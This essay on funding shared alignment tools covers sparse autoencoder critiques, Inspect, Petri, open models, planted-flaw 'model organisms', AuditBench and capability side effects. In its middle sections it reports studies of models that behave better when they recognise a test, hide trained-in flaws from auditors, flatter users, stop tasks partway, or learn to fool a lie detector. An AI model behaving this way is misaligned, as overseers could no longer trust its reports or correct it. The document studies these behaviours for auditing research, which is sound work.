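Some doubts about sparse autoencoders have grown. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and tested how many of the features four leading types of sparse autoencoder could find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four types found only 7% to 9% of the features and the best found 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so a researcher who looked only at that score would not have known that most of the features were missing.

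They also trained autoencoders on real models while holding some parts at or near random values. These did almost as well as normal ones on the standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

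Partly random autoencoders can still have plenty of room to learn. In one version, each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, that is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, while two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So some of these autoencoders may have learned rough versions of the usual features. The experiment is strong evidence that the standard tests are too easy, but weaker evidence that the features are meaningless.

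Simple methods have also continued to outperform sparse autoencoders at steering models. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. Adding the difference between the model's average activations for different languages scored 84.5, while steering with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) claims in its subtitle that *Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise*. If that is right, transcoders may sometimes add little to the neurons researchers already had.

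Even so, people kept making and using dictionaries. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a successor to Gemma Scope that covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. The team acknowledged in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given such research a lower priority, but hoped the tools would be useful to others. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) has since used them to study how further training changes a model, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) has used them to study whether feature labels hold up across languages and rewordings.

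Neuronpedia has broadened again. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, shows that most of its main releases in 2026 were for other methods. One of these, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into ordinary text. Kantamneni, who had helped show the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, is among its authors.

### A quick correction or a detour

This history can make shared tools look good. The first influential papers appeared in 2023 and the main negative results about a year and a half later, which is fast compared with the ten-year Human Brain Project. DeepMind tested dictionaries it had made and published. Chanin, who co-wrote SAELens, also co-wrote *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which shows that allowing the wrong number of active features produces incorrect features. Neuronpedia hosts data from a Stanford project called *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. When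 hundreds of people use the same few dictionaries, a flaw that one of them finds matters to all the others, who can check it themselves.

But the tools may also have drawn a young field to one method before anyone had tested it properly, as in the streetlight effect. Linear probes take little compute and are much older than sparse autoencoders, so somebody could have compared the two in 2023. One commenter on DeepMind's results recalled that a group had steered models very well that year using differences between average activations. The group reported this only in one figure of a longer paper. Three years later, the same simple technique won the language benchmark by 42 points.

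Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey covers 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, with one from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 up to mid-October. They warn against reading this as a growth curve, partly because they date a paper by its published version, which can come out a year after the first draft. Still, the counts suggest that the negative results did not end researchers' enthusiasm. Of the 138 studies, 61 (44%) were mainly about how to build dictionaries or work with their features, and only 17 were mainly about safety or alignment.

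The unfavourable reading seems more accurate for the period before 2025. Shared dictionaries made the comparison easier, but they don't explain why it took so long. The favourable reading fits the later period, when critics could use the same public tools as everyone else. Kuhn's warning about measuring before you have a sound theory applies much more to dictionaries than to libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight. These libraries give access to a model's activations without assuming anything about what they mean, so they are as useful to a sceptic as to an enthusiast. A dictionary is built on the theory that concepts are directions and that only a few are active at once.

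It is also unclear how much of the crowding the tools caused. Neuronpedia turned to sparse autoencoders after the 2023 papers got researchers excited about them, so researchers might have rushed to the method even without the tools and trained their own dictionaries at greater expense.

### What data would help to decide

Gemma Scope offers a natural experiment because in mid-2024 it gave Gemma 2 2B and 9B free dictionaries for every layer, while some open-weight models of similar size had none. Someone could count the interpretability papers on each model before and after the release, by method. If the dictionaries drew researchers away from other methods, papers using probes or studying individual neurons should have declined on these two models relative to the comparison models. If those papers held steady while work on sparse autoencoders grew, the dictionaries added research without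 displacing any. The comparison would miss researchers who switched models to get the dictionaries, so it would also need to track individual authors.

One could test whether shared tools speed up correction by measuring how long each new interpretability method went before somebody compared it with a strong simple alternative. Shorter delays for methods with shared tools would support the view that the tools speed up correction. The answer would be rough, because there are few methods to compare and popular ones attract critics with or without tools.

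Some of the records already exist. Lamsiyah and colleagues have published a register of their 138 studies, which could show whether the share of studies with a strong comparison has risen since 2024. NDIF has an automated system that finds papers citing or using its tools. NDIF's users can study a model however they like. If they concentrated on sparse autoencoders as much as Neuronpedia's users did, Neuronpedia's dictionaries were probably not the main cause of that concentration.

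## Evaluation software, open models and compute for alignment research

Researchers can do much alignment research without a model's activations, by giving the model tasks and recording what it does. If the task involves editing files or browsing the web, they need a sealed-off computer for the model to work on, a log of every step, and a way to repeat the test on another company's model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built Inspect, software that provides all this, and released it for free in May 2024. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests.

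### Who uses Inspect, and who pays for it

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is better evidence of demand, because it replaced its own working test software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* praises the extra features and the developers, who often answered complex questions within minutes or hours. METR, which also tests models, has built its own platform on top of Inspect. caBIG, by contrast, had to pay cancer centres to introduce its tools.

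Upkeep has been harder. Arcadia Impact, which maintains Inspect Evals under contract to UK AISI, asked in 2025 for enough money to go from 1.5 full-time staff to three. It got enough for 1.2, partly because the contract now had to cover value-added tax. That paid for about two-thirds of the programming time it needed to answer bug reports and review new code promptly. Users were already complaining about tests that crashed or silently gave wrong results, and some duplicated work by rechecking the tests themselves. Arcadia asked for $50,000 to cover the gap and got it from individuals giving away money on a donor's behalf. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, thought a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

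### Automated audits

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for finding bad behaviour that nobody has written a precise test for. A researcher writes a short scenario, such as one in which the model comes across private information that could clear somebody's name. An "auditor" model then plays the users and operates the simulated tools, and a "judge" model scores the conversation for traits such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

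Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 scenarios. It warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on how many of the scenarios invite a given behaviour. Petri can show that one model deceives users more than another, but not how often either will do so in ordinary use, much as a thermoscope shows which of two objects is hotter without giving their temperatures.

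Models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave better when they do. After Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter for implausible moves by the auditor, Claude models said they were being tested about 47% less often, though a model may recognize a test without saying so. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the temptations had become less obvious and the models missed them, so a better score does not always mean that a model behaves better.

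In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. Users no longer have to rely on one of the companies being tested to run the test.

### Models released with their training history

An open-weight model comes with its final parameters. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training). Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is an early example. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes the OLMo family, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a newer fully open model with 16 billion parameters, trained on AMD chips.

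Researchers can detect bias in a finished model, but they need checkpoints (copies saved during training) to find out when it arose. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses checkpoints to follow bias through each stage of OLMo 2's training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares about 20 checkpoints from each of several models, including OLMo and Pythia, to find the order in which skills appear. In brain research, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) relies mainly on OLMo 2 because it was the best model of its size with enough checkpoints.

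These examples show that open models make new kinds of experiment possible, though not how common such work is. In the model of ideas and experiments, this raises *b*, the number of experiments each idea can support.

### Why researchers plant flaws

If a tool for detecting misalignment finds nothing wrong with a new model, either the model is fine or the tool missed something. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misalignment arises by itself, researchers often don't know the truth they would need to check the tool's result. They therefore train models to have a particular flaw, so they can score the tool against a known answer. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

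Running the tool on a matching model without the flaw shows how often it raises false alarms. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five pairs of flawed and matching models. In one pair, the flawed model does roughly 25% to 60% of a list of tasks and then stops, while the matching model was trained on good answers to the same requests.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a much larger collection of 56 models, four for each of 14 planted flaws, such as flattering every user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained each model not to admit to its flaw. An AI agent then questioned each model, using a different tool in each run, and made ten guesses per run about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

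| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

AuditBench gives auditing tools a common test, as ImageNet did for vision programs, and several popular tools did badly on it. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although with one group of models they raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The auditing agent often did worse with Petri because it pursued whatever Petri had flagged instead of exploring on its own. The test used Petri's first version, whose scenarios mostly concerned sabotage. The scoring is generous, since an agent that makes ten guesses isn't penalized for nine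 wrong ones. A company checking a real model would have to work out which of the ten to believe.

### How a planted flaw can mislead

The agent's success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the flaw. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents describing the flaw. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been trained more strictly not to confess.

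Some planted flaws are unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models altered by extra training. The researchers ran each model and its original on random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", even though the text had nothing to do with cooking. With this information, an AI agent was over 30 times better at identifying the details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the extra training mostly removed these traces. A flaw that a model picks up from a few of its billions of training examples might also leave no such trace.

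Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in language models. They adjusted the training so that almost all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Detection methods still did much better on some of these models than on others, and which models were easier depended on the quirk and the detection method. Quirks blended into OLMo 2's original training were often harder to find than those added afterwards. The researchers could try blending, the more realistic method, because Ai2 had published the training data.

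Planting a flaw in a model can also make the flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines models that follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The original training had taught some of these models to reply only "yes" or "no", so they gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them. The rule was harder to discover only because the training had damaged the models. Wang and colleagues reduce such damage by averaging a flawed model's parameters with those of the model it was trained from, which preserves more of its normal abilities but weakens the flaw somewhat.

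Testing a tool on deliberately planted flaws can make its score too high or too low, so a funder can't correct the bias by lowering every score a little. Alignment researchers don't yet have a fixed reference point like the steam point that thermometer makers settled on. For now, the best approach is to test each tool on flaws planted in several ways and to distrust any tool that works on flaws planted in only one way.

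### Computing time

Computing time, unlike software, gets used up, so funders have to ration it. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by UK AISI, can give its grant holders cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and considers requests for computing case by case.

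There is little evidence that subsidized computing helps alignment research. NDIF's list of papers is short, and UK AISI didn't report how much computing the projects received when it announced the Alignment Project's grants.

### Where the new money went

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million, a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund announced its first 60 grants and a new total of £27 million in February 2026.

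OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of this. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the gift did not influence which projects were chosen.

UK AISI promised another round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", without giving a reason. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. Several members of the team that ran the fund have left to start Resolution, the non-profit with the $160 million grant.

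Resolution will receive $108 million of that grant as a base. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The base includes a "small regranting budget", which Resolution will divide between outside research and "shared community infrastructure that we depend on". It has not announced the size of either share.

Published descriptions of five of the 60 projects give a rough idea of how much of this money is for reusable tools. UK AISI describes an AI system designed to be safe, a study of the economics of controlling AI, and a more predictable way to train models. Stanford MS&E, a department with two of the grants, describes a mathematical model of misalignment and a study of what data would reveal people's honest preferences. All five look like single research projects, although the training method could become software that others use.

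Five projects are a very small sample. Even if 26 of the 60 were tools, a random five would include none about one time in 20. These five also weren't random, since UK AISI picked its three to show the fund's range. The best guesses below assume that a tenth of the Alignment Project's money went to tools, and that Resolution will regrant 5% of its base and spend half of that on infrastructure. The high figures assume that 26 average-sized grants went to tools, and that Resolution will regrant 10% of its base and spend all of that on infrastructure.

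| Source of money | Total | Tools, best guess | Tools, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | $36 million | $3.6 million | $16 million |
| Resolution | $160 million | $2.7 million | $11 million |
| Both | $196 million | $6 million (3%) | $27 million (14%) |

The true figure could also be close to zero. Sorting all 60 awards by hand would narrow the range for the Alignment Project, but Resolution's share will stay a guess until it publishes its grants. That share would rise sharply if Resolution gave similar organizations the software it is building to automate research, as it hopes to do.

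So single projects and one organization's own research probably got at least 85% of this money. The whole field may spend a larger share on tools, because these two sources leave out UK AISI's spending on Inspect, Anthropic's on Petri, Ai2's on OLMo and the NSF's on NDIF. Even so, money for upkeep seems to be small and hard to find. The $50,000 that Arcadia needed for Inspect Evals is about a three-thousandth of Resolution's grant.

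### What outsiders still lack

Outsiders can test many of the strongest models with Inspect or Petri, which need only a model's replies, but they can't see those models' activations, training data or checkpoints. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models on NDIF come without a full training history. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often have difficulty doing work that requires its most advanced models and a lot of compute.

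It is unclear how much the missing activations matter. On AuditBench, the best tools worked without them. But some of those tools needed unusual control over the conversation, such as writing the start of the model's reply, which a company's public service may not allow. Methods that read activations may also improve.

The lack of access to training runs is probably more serious. Szablewski and colleagues could change OLMo 2's training data and repeat part of its training to see the effect, but the model had only a billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies can do this with a leading model, so outsiders can't check whether the results hold at that scale. They also lack models with flaws that arose naturally during training. Companies presumably find some of these flaws in their own models. If a company released one of these models with its training history, researchers could check whether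 tools that find planted flaws also find natural ones.

Better security might persuade companies to share more. Resolution expects some of the most advanced models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods, and thinks companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that haven't invested heavily in security. Small groups can't easily afford that investment, which is one of Resolution's reasons for being large. But strict security could also limit what Resolution shares with everyone else, and it says it doesn't yet know how to reconcile security with sharing.

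## Criteria for public funding of alignment tools

Little of the new alignment money seems to go to shared tools. For a funder who wants to pay for more of them, the record of other fields suggests seven tests for choosing among them.

1. Rival research programmes would all use the tool. Alignment researchers disagree about methods, and a tool built on one school's theory loses most of its value if the theory is wrong. A tool passes if groups that disagree with each other already use it, or have set aside staff time to try it.
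2. A prototype already has users. GenePattern and Lean had users before they got large grants, while most of the tools that caBIG started itself never caught on. The sign to look for is people outside the builder's own group who use the prototype without anyone paying them to.
3. Researchers can check its output against something known. Thermometer makers could correct their instruments because they had touch and fixed points to compare them with. The builder should be able to show cases with a known answer where the tool gets it right, including cases where the right answer is that nothing is wrong.
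4. No company would supply it openly. Public money adds little if a firm would give the tool away or sell it at a price researchers can afford. A good candidate costs a lot to make and little to copy, and nobody has released or promised an equivalent.
5. Progress has a measurable target. Without one, a funder can't tell a delay from a failure. The target should be a number that an outsider can check and that describes what users can do, such as the size of the largest model they can study.
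6. Somebody will pay for upkeep. FlyBase and EBRAINS show what happens otherwise. The application should name the payer and the yearly cost after the grant ends.
7. It helps safety more than it speeds up AI capabilities. A tool could give safety researchers a better view of models and also shorten the time they have to use it. The signs for this test need a longer explanation, which comes below.

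The prototype test would exclude any tool that nobody has built yet. That is acceptable for large grants because a first version is often cheap. Krauss's ten inventors each spent under $10,000 on parts, which an ordinary research grant can cover.

### Where published criteria disagree

The German government's fund for open software has the most similar list. Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund* asks how widely other software relies on a project, whether important work on it lacks money, and whether the applicants know the technology well. It does not pay for prototypes, so a funder with the same rule could pay to maintain nnsight today but could not have funded its first version. NSF's X-Labs programme, by contrast, accepts teams that have only an early concept. According to Stony Brook University's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, a guide for the university's own applicants, a team must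 explain why existing organizations can't do the work and describe what it will achieve in five to seven years.

The two agencies also treat commercial interest differently. The German agency looks for software that others have neglected, as Marblestone and Gamick do when they choose focused research organizations. NSF wants platforms that private investors will pay to expand. A tool that investors like could therefore do well with NSF but fail the German agency's test.

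Alignment researchers disagree more about what counts as success. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want people to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. Their checklist includes whether a method beats ordinary alternatives such as rewording the prompt, a comparison researchers took too long to make for sparse autoencoders. They also report the opposing view of David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. If Bau is right, funders who set targets for practical results would reject good tools. They can avoid some of this problem by setting targets for the tool rather than for the discoveries people make with it, as astronomers did with the Very Large Array.

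Neither the German criteria nor the requirements in Stony Brook's guide include anything like the capabilities test. Resolution has a version of it, since its founders plan to publish openly by default, but only after checking whether a result could do harm if others used it. Orgad and colleagues count both better safety and better performance as successes, while some of the researchers they cite consider better performance a harmful side effect.

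### Whether safety tools make models stronger

Anyone who understands a model better can more easily improve it. AI companies have far more staff and money than alignment researchers, so they may gain the most from a free tool. If stronger models arrive sooner as a result, alignment researchers have less time to finish their work. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 forum post that collects several researchers' opinions, adds that the more useful interpretability research is, the more harm it probably does. On this view, interpretability may have done little for capabilities so far only because it hasn't been very useful for anything yet.

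The best-known example is the induction head, a part of a language model that looks back for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If an article has already mentioned Marie Curie, an induction head helps the model continue "Marie" with "Curie". Interpretability researchers found these heads in transformers, the design behind most language models. State-space models, a rival design, lacked such a mechanism, and engineers used the finding to improve them. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* links two new designs, H3 and Hyena, to this research, and Orgad and colleagues add a third, Mamba. The case study, whose conclusion doesn't cover Mamba, finds that H3 and Hyena probably won't bring powerful AI much closer but that they make the general worry more credible.

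Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives more examples, including one from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing a network's answers to find a better ImageNet classifier. Potts wants more successes like this but could not name a clear one in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its replies, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without tracing it to anything inside the model. Orgad and colleagues mention a later case that looks better for safety, in which Anthropic studied a Claude model's activations during a safety audit. Even so, this record should worry a funder who buys interpretability tools for safety.

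Commercial interest has since grown. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a plan to use interpretability during training. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants tools that show both changes as they happen and let the developer keep only the maths. The same tools might let a developer remove flattery or dishonesty. But Goodfire also expects models to learn more from each example, which would make strong models cheaper to train.

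Using a tool in training could also ruin it as a safety check. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops flagging lies, the model may have learned to fool the detector. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, and reports an experiment on false statements in which the detector still worked on the model after training. It acknowledges that its proposed solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use on a leading model.

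*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a model designed from the start so that people can trace its output to concepts and training data. It has 8 billion parameters and is competitive with open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computing to train. If the interpretable design is the reason, the same work improves safety and reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. The comparison can't establish that the design is the reason, because models from different groups differ in many other ways.

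Evaluation tools raise a similar concern. According to a commenter on *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, a benchmark can speed up AI by giving companies a target to compete over, helping them measure their progress, and attracting investors. OpenAI released the set of programming problems described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) as part of its safety framework, to help track how well models could act on their own. AI companies soon began advertising their scores on these problems.

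### The replies, and a way to apply the test

In the 2023 post, Neel Nanda argues that researchers who tried to trace every indirect effect of their work would never get anything done. He would ask only whether a result directly helps someone build stronger models without adding to anyone's understanding of them. Stephen Casper argues that capabilities researchers have little use for techniques that make a network easier to understand, because these often make it perform worse. If Adebayo's results hold up, they weaken Casper's argument.

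Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer a large community whose members share freely with each other but not with the rest of the world. The post recommends showing risky findings to a few trusted people first. Both ideas are hard to combine with shared infrastructure, which is supposed to reach people the builder has never met. The builder can still refuse people access to a hosted service, but can't take back a library once people have downloaded it.

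There is a better reply for evaluation tools. Many governments and companies plan to take precautions once models have certain abilities, and Open Philanthropy argues that such plans depend on accurate tests. Developers have private tests and use their own models every day, so governments probably learn more from a public result than developers do.

These replies are fairly convincing for general-purpose tools that the leading companies already have in some form. For example, a company can read its own models' activations whether or not a university can. The replies are much less convincing for a new method that shows how to train a better model. A tool is therefore more likely to pass if most of the people who gain from it work outside the leading companies.

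For benchmarks, another sign is how closely scores follow models' general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) shows a close correlation for many safety benchmarks. If larger models do better on a test of honesty only because they know more facts, any company that trains a larger model could advertise it as progress on safety. It is hard to predict which benchmarks have this problem, so the paper recommends that new ones report the correlation. A funder could require this at little cost, since it takes only a few existing models of different strengths.

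### What AI agents change

Building software tools used to take mainly programmers' time. Resolution's founders report that coding agents have improved so quickly since late 2025 that AI can now run experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one such system, in which an AI agent directs two others, one that extracts features with a sparse autoencoder and one that explains what they mean. The directing agent's instructions forbid it to invent new tasks, so the system saves labour but people still choose the questions.

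AI may not be ready to choose which alignment tools to fund. The founders of Resolution are impressed by its recent progress in mathematics, such as the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. But they say research also takes judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that the best human researchers still have more of it than any model. They also warn that when AI work depends on this kind of judgement, some of its mistakes will be very hard to catch. AI may do well in mathematics partly because people can check a proof, which they can't do for many alignment problems.

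Programming is therefore probably no longer tool builders' main shortage, but agents can't grant permission to study a company's model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers depend on access that companies give voluntarily. One person told Axios that, as a result, "you have to stay on their good side," and also blamed this dependence for short testing periods. Agents also make computing scarcer because they use so much of it. Resolution's founders expect most of their impact to come from automation, and are preparing to raise at least ten times their initial goal of $100 million to $150 million if their early work succeeds.

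Verified data become more valuable too. If an agent can write ten programs for detecting deception overnight, somebody has to test them on models with known flaws to find out which work. So a funder should now give more weight to whether people can check a tool's output, and hesitate to pay large teams to write software. Shared software would still be useful as a common standard. If every laboratory has an agent write its own version of TransformerLens, small differences between the versions could make results hard to compare.

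### A scored example

The table shows scores for five candidates on each test, from 0 (fails) to 2 (clearly passes). The scores are illustrative, and people who know the tools well would change some of them.

| Test | Hosted access to large models' internals | Library of models with known flaws | Upkeep of interpretability libraries | Evaluation software | Very large feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
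| Rivals would all use it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prototype has users | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output can be checked | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No company would supply it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Measurable target | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upkeep has a payer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety more than capabilities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |

Hosted access gets full marks for checking because a researcher can run a small model on the service and on their own machine, then compare the activations. It gets 1 on the test about companies because cloud firms rent similar machines to anyone. The library of flawed models loses a point for checking because planted flaws may differ from natural ones, but it does well on safety because a model with a known flaw is little help in building a stronger one. The dictionary gets 0 on the test about rivals because it relies on a disputed theory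 of how models represent concepts. It also gets 0 for checking because trained and partly random dictionaries scored almost the same on the standard tests. It gets 0 on the test about companies because Google has given away two large sets of dictionaries.

The next table shows the totals when one test counts double.

| Test that counts double | Hosted access | Flawed models | Library upkeep | Evaluation software | Feature dictionary |
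|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would all use it | 11 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 5 |
| Prototype has users | 10 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Output can be checked | 11 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| No company would supply it | 10 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Measurable target | 11 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Upkeep has a payer | 9 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Safety more than capabilities | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

Library upkeep always ranks first or ties for first, and the dictionary always ranks last. The order in between depends on the weights. Hosted access ranks above evaluation software when the criterion for checking or the target is given double weight, and below it when the criterion for users or upkeep is.

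Changing a single score can matter more than changing a weight. If a funder thinks interpretability libraries help capabilities as much as safety and gives them 0 on the last test, their total drops to 10, the same as the flawed models. If safety also counts double, the flawed models lead 12 to 10. So the scores are good enough to reject the dictionary, but not to choose confidently among the other four.

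Adding up scores also gives every zero the same weight, even though funding can fix some and not others. Hosted access scores 0 on upkeep, but a funder can fix that by promising to pay for the machines. Money alone can't make a dictionary's features checkable, so a funder could reasonably reject any tool that scores 0 on checkability, whatever its total.

The totals also leave out cost. Hosted access through NDIF took a $9 million grant, while upkeep for Inspect Evals needed only $50,000. A funder with a few hundred thousand dollars should probably start with upkeep, even if hosted access scored higher.

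### Paying in stages

A funder who can't rank candidates with confidence can give several of them small grants and decide later which to keep funding. NSF plans to do this with X-Labs. Each team gets up to $1.5 million for about nine months, and the teams NSF selects then get up to $50 million a year for two or three years.

Funding tools in stages can save a lot of money. Suppose ten proposed tools would each cost $5 million to finish, and only two would be useful. Funding all ten would cost $50 million, or $25 million per useful tool. Suppose instead that each team first gets $500,000, and the funder's review then stops six of the eight bad projects. The first grants cost $5 million and the four remaining projects need another $18 million, for a total of $23 million, or $11.5 million per useful tool. If the review also stops one of the good projects by mistake, the funder spends $18.5 million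 for one useful tool, which is still less than $25 million, but the field loses the other useful tool.

Funders should publish their criteria for continuing a project before the first grant starts. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reports that NSF had not yet written its criteria for the second stage when the first proposals were coming due in July 2026. Waiting lets NSF learn from the early teams, but those teams can't tell what they have to show, and it will be easier for NSF to make excuses for a project it likes.

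For the library of flawed models, the first grant could be $500,000 for nine months. The team would plant five flaws in three different ways each, and train matching models without them. At the decision point, the funder would check two things:

- whether at least three outside groups have used the models in their own work without payment, including one that studies behaviour and one that studies activations
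- whether the models separate good detection methods from bad ones, which they can't do if every method finds all the flaws or none of them

If the answer to either question is no, the funding stops, though teams that started late can get one three-month extension. The rule doesn't require discoveries, because nine months is too short to expect any.

A tool that meets the criteria also needs a rule for when to stop funding its maintenance. The funder could pay for a year at a time as long as enough outside groups still use the tool and nobody else offers a good replacement. It should also reserve some of the money, perhaps a tenth, for shutting the tool down. When the National Cancer Institute's review panel called for a halt to caBIG's software projects, it also asked for a plan to support the laboratories that depended on them. A small tool needs the same kind of plan, with enough money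 to publish the final files and help the remaining users switch to something else.
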